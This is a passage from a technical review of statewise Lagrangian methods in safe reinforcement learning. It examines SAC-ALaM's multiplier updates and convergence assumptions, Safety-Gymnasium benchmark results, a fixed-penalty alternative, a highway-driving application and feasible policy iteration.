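v = √(E_s[ m(s)² ])

and multiplies ρ by 1.01 if v is greater than 1/ρ, up to the maximum of 5. The reasoning is that where the constraint binds, the target rule gives F = (new λ − old λ)/ρ, so the same change in the multiplier goes with a smaller violation when ρ is larger. Since m is −λ/ρ in a state with plenty of room, v also counts states that are safe but still have a positive multiplier. For a batch made up of the two cases above, m is 0.3 and −0.5, v is 0.41, and ρ stays at 2 because 0.41 is less than ½.

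Zhang and colleagues do not list a starting value for ρ. If ρ started at 1, it would take 162 increases to reach its maximum of 5, after which it stays constant. The algorithm checks whether to increase ρ once every 200 gradient steps, so ρ could reach its maximum in about 32,000 steps, less than 1% of a run with one gradient step per environment step.

SAC-ALaM also updates the multiplier much more slowly. It updates the policy 200 times for every five updates of the multiplier network, a ratio of 40 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in feasible actor-critic. The policy's learning rate is also ten times the multiplier's. Some of SAC-ALaM's stability could therefore come from the slower multiplier, which SafeRL-Kit had already recommended.

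### What the convergence theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the exact version of ALaM, the sequence of multiplier functions converges weakly to an optimal one (Theorem 1). They also prove that any weak limit of a subsequence of the policies is globally optimal for the constrained problem (Theorem 2).

In the proof of Theorem 1, each new multiplier function maximizes the dual objective minus 1/(2ρ) times its squared distance from the old function. Such an update never moves the multipliers further from any optimal solution, which is why the multiplier for state B approached 4/3 without overshooting.

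Weak convergence is a limited guarantee for a statewise method, because the average multiplier over any region of states converges but the multiplier in an individual state may not. The successive changes shrink to zero, so any persistent oscillation must keep slowing down.

The theorems also need the following conditions:

- The set of states is bounded and closed, and the set of actions is also convex.
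- The return J and the excess F are bounded and change continuously with the policy.
- J is concave in the policy, and F is convex in the policy for every state.
- The networks represent every function exactly, and each policy update finds the true minimum.

Convexity is the hardest condition to accept. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right. Both policies have zero safety cost, so convexity would require their average to have zero cost too, but the average policy steers the car straight into the obstacle. Any task with two ways around a hazard violates the condition, including most navigation tasks.

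Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that other work usually obtains convexity by representing a policy by how often it visits each state and action, since return and cost are linear in those frequencies. They found this hard to extend to infinitely many multipliers, so they instead assume convexity as a condition for a global saddle point.

The proof also starts from an optimal multiplier, but the listed conditions do not guarantee that one exists. The earlier example of a feasible state whose multiplier diverges under a limit of zero meets all these conditions for speeds between 0 and 4. Its multiplier grows forever under ALaM too, although the policy still approaches the correct speed of zero. If an initial state is infeasible, the problem has no solution.

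### Eight tasks on SAC

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. The robots include a point, a car, a swimmer, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. Depending on the task, the robot must run under a speed limit, reach a goal among hazards, circle at speed without leaving a strip, or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Each method ran for four million environment steps with five random seeds.

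Four of the seven baselines combine SAC with a form of Lagrangian. SAC-Lag has a scalar multiplier, and SAC-LagNet is feasible actor-critic under another name. Together they allow a comparison of a scalar multiplier with a multiplier network on SAC, which the original experiments lacked. SAC-PID adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller that also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. ASAC takes its squared penalty from an earlier augmented Lagrangian method for PPO. The other baselines are a SAC version of feasible policy iteration and two on-policy methods, P3O and CRPO.

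SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet both oscillated heavily. On the button tasks, SAC-Lag violated the constraint severely, while SAC-LagNet was too cautious and lost return. SAC-PID and ASAC were steadier but often ended with lower returns. SAC-ALaM had the best combination of return and cost averaged over all eight tasks, with narrower confidence intervals.

These results appear in learning curves and a summary plot, without a table of scores, so the size of each gap is hard to judge. The summary plot averages the last 10% of training and rescales each task so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. The scale therefore depends on which methods are compared. If one baseline has a very high cost on a task, the others look close together on that task.

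An ablation replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the squared penalty. This version oscillated more and had lower returns and more violations. The result is direct evidence for the regression update. Given the printed loss, though, the benefit may come from the floor at zero or the step size rather than from a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues did not test regression without the squared penalty, so the penalty's contribution is less clear.

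Heatmaps also show how the multiplier changes with the robot's speed. In the goal task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers around an obstacle rose as the robot moved faster, since it would need more room to brake. Inside the obstacle they fell, since a faster robot gets out sooner. In the circle task, the map was symmetric for a stationary robot and shifted to the right for one moving east. SAC-LagNet's multipliers were high almost everywhere at high speed.

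These patterns make physical sense, but they resemble a map of the cost value more than a map of true multipliers. A state inside an obstacle already has a cost of 1, whatever the policy does next, so it is infeasible under a limit of 0.1 and its correct multiplier is infinite. The training target for its multiplier is always at least 0.9ρ above the current multiplier, so the finite number on the map depends on when training stopped. Comparing the maps with the cost critic's estimates, which already rank states by danger, would have been a useful check.

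### A fixed penalty in place of the network

Zhang and colleagues, the SafeRL-Kit team, had earlier removed the multiplier network altogether. Their method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, trains the policy to minimise

E_s[ −Q(s,a) + κ max(0, Q_C(s,a) − d) ]

where κ is a constant. They prove that this has the same solution as the statewise Lagrangian if an optimal multiplier function exists and κ is at least as large as its largest value.

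κ max(0, F) is the largest value that λF can take when λ lies between 0 and κ, so the fixed penalty is the statewise Lagrangian with every multiplier capped at κ and set immediately to the value that maximizes λF. In the example with two starting states and κ = 5, state A stays at speed 4 because its cost value of 4 is under the limit of 6 and incurs no penalty. In state B, each unit of speed above 2 adds 15 to the penalty and at most 4 to the reward, so the policy stops at 2. One constant reproduces the statewise optimum, which a scalar multiplier cannot do because it also penalizes cost in states that are under the limit.

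The designer does not know beforehand how large κ must be, as with the cap that Yu and colleagues put on the multiplier. The weight on cost also jumps from 0 to κ as soon as a state crosses its limit, whereas in ALaM it grows with the violation.

SafeRL-Kit used κ = 5 on all six of its tasks. On SpeedLimit, it also tested 0.5, 1 and 2, and the learning curves were almost identical once κ was large enough. The fixed penalty alone left 5.05% of test steps unsafe on this task, compared with about 1% for feasible actor-critic. Adding the method's second stage, which corrects each action before the robot takes it, reduced this to 0.63%. The correction uses up to 20 small gradient steps to lower the cost critic's estimate, and raises the computing time per decision from 0.5 to 2.5 milliseconds.

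### A multiplier for highway driving

In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025, first presented at a 2023 conference), Fischer, Steiner and colleagues kept the statewise multiplier but trained with PPO on a simulated three-lane highway. Their cost comes from a safety index, a formula that rises as the car gets closer to another vehicle or approaches it faster. The cost is positive when the index is too high and fails to fall, and it can be as low as −0.1 when the car is driving safely. The cost value can therefore be negative, so multipliers can fall even with a limit of zero.

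Fischer and colleagues describe the multiplier as a state value function learned from complementary slackness. They give no loss or update rule, so it is unclear how their update differs from gradient ascent.

By the end of training, their method had less than half the rate of collisions and road exits of plain PPO. In a test of 1,000 episodes, 30.8% ended in a collision or off the road in light traffic, and 54.0% in dense traffic. When the learned policy supplied starting trajectories to a conventional planner, the rates fell to 21.5% and 35.3%. The experiment shows that a constraint helps, but they did not train a version with a scalar multiplier, so it does not test whether the constraint needs a multiplier for each state.

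### Separate rules inside and outside the feasible region

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the trade-off between reward and cost that a multiplier represents. They objected that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety and return only at the end of training, and that the policy can get worse at any point before then.

Feasible policy iteration repeats three steps. It computes the reward value of the current policy, identifies the feasible region (the states from which that policy never violates a constraint), and then improves the policy. Outside the region, the policy minimises future violation and ignores reward. Inside it, the policy maximises reward using only actions that keep the state in the region. Because reward has no influence in infeasible states, they do not need an infinite multiplier.

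In a deterministic problem with finitely many states and actions, Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks between iterations and that the reward value inside it never decreases. Each iteration multiplies the gap between the current and the best possible measure of violation by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 the gap at least halves every 69 iterations. Unlike the ALaM theorems, these results do not require convexity, but they do require exact values for every state.

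The practical version, FPI-SAC, trains a network G(s,a) to predict γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. It counts an action as feasible if G is below 0.1, which for γ = 0.99 means no violation for about 229 steps. For feasible actions, the policy's loss adds a barrier, −(1/t) log(0.1 − G), to the usual SAC terms. The barrier gives G a weight of 1/(t(0.1 − G)), which grows without bound as an action nears the threshold. Like a statewise multiplier, this weight depends on the state, but it is computed from a formula instead of accumulating from past violations. Because t grows during training, the barrier's effect is limited to actions closer and closer to the threshold.

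Yang and colleagues ran tests on four control tasks, with one episode from each point on a grid over the feasible starting states, which suits statewise safety. The first number in each entry is the percentage of episodes with a violation. The second is the return, averaged over three seeds and scaled so that 0 matches a planner that knows the dynamics and −1 matches a random policy.

| Task | SAC with a scalar multiplier | FPI-SAC |
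|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0.00 / −0.20 | 0.00 / −0.01 |
| Lane keeping | 0.00 / −0.22 | 0.00 / −0.25 |
| Pendulum | 0.00 / −0.59 | 0.00 / −0.10 |
| Quadrotor | 8.89 / −5.81 | 0.00 / −0.03 |

The scalar multiplier was as safe as FPI-SAC on three of the four tasks and had a similar return on lane keeping. It clearly failed only on the quadrotor. Yang and colleagues did not include a multiplier network. When Zhang and colleagues later compared feasible policy iteration with SAC-ALaM, they found feasible policy iteration too cautious on the button tasks, where it sacrificed return. A hard boundary could cause this, because if G is slightly too high for a safe action, reward stops counting for that action.
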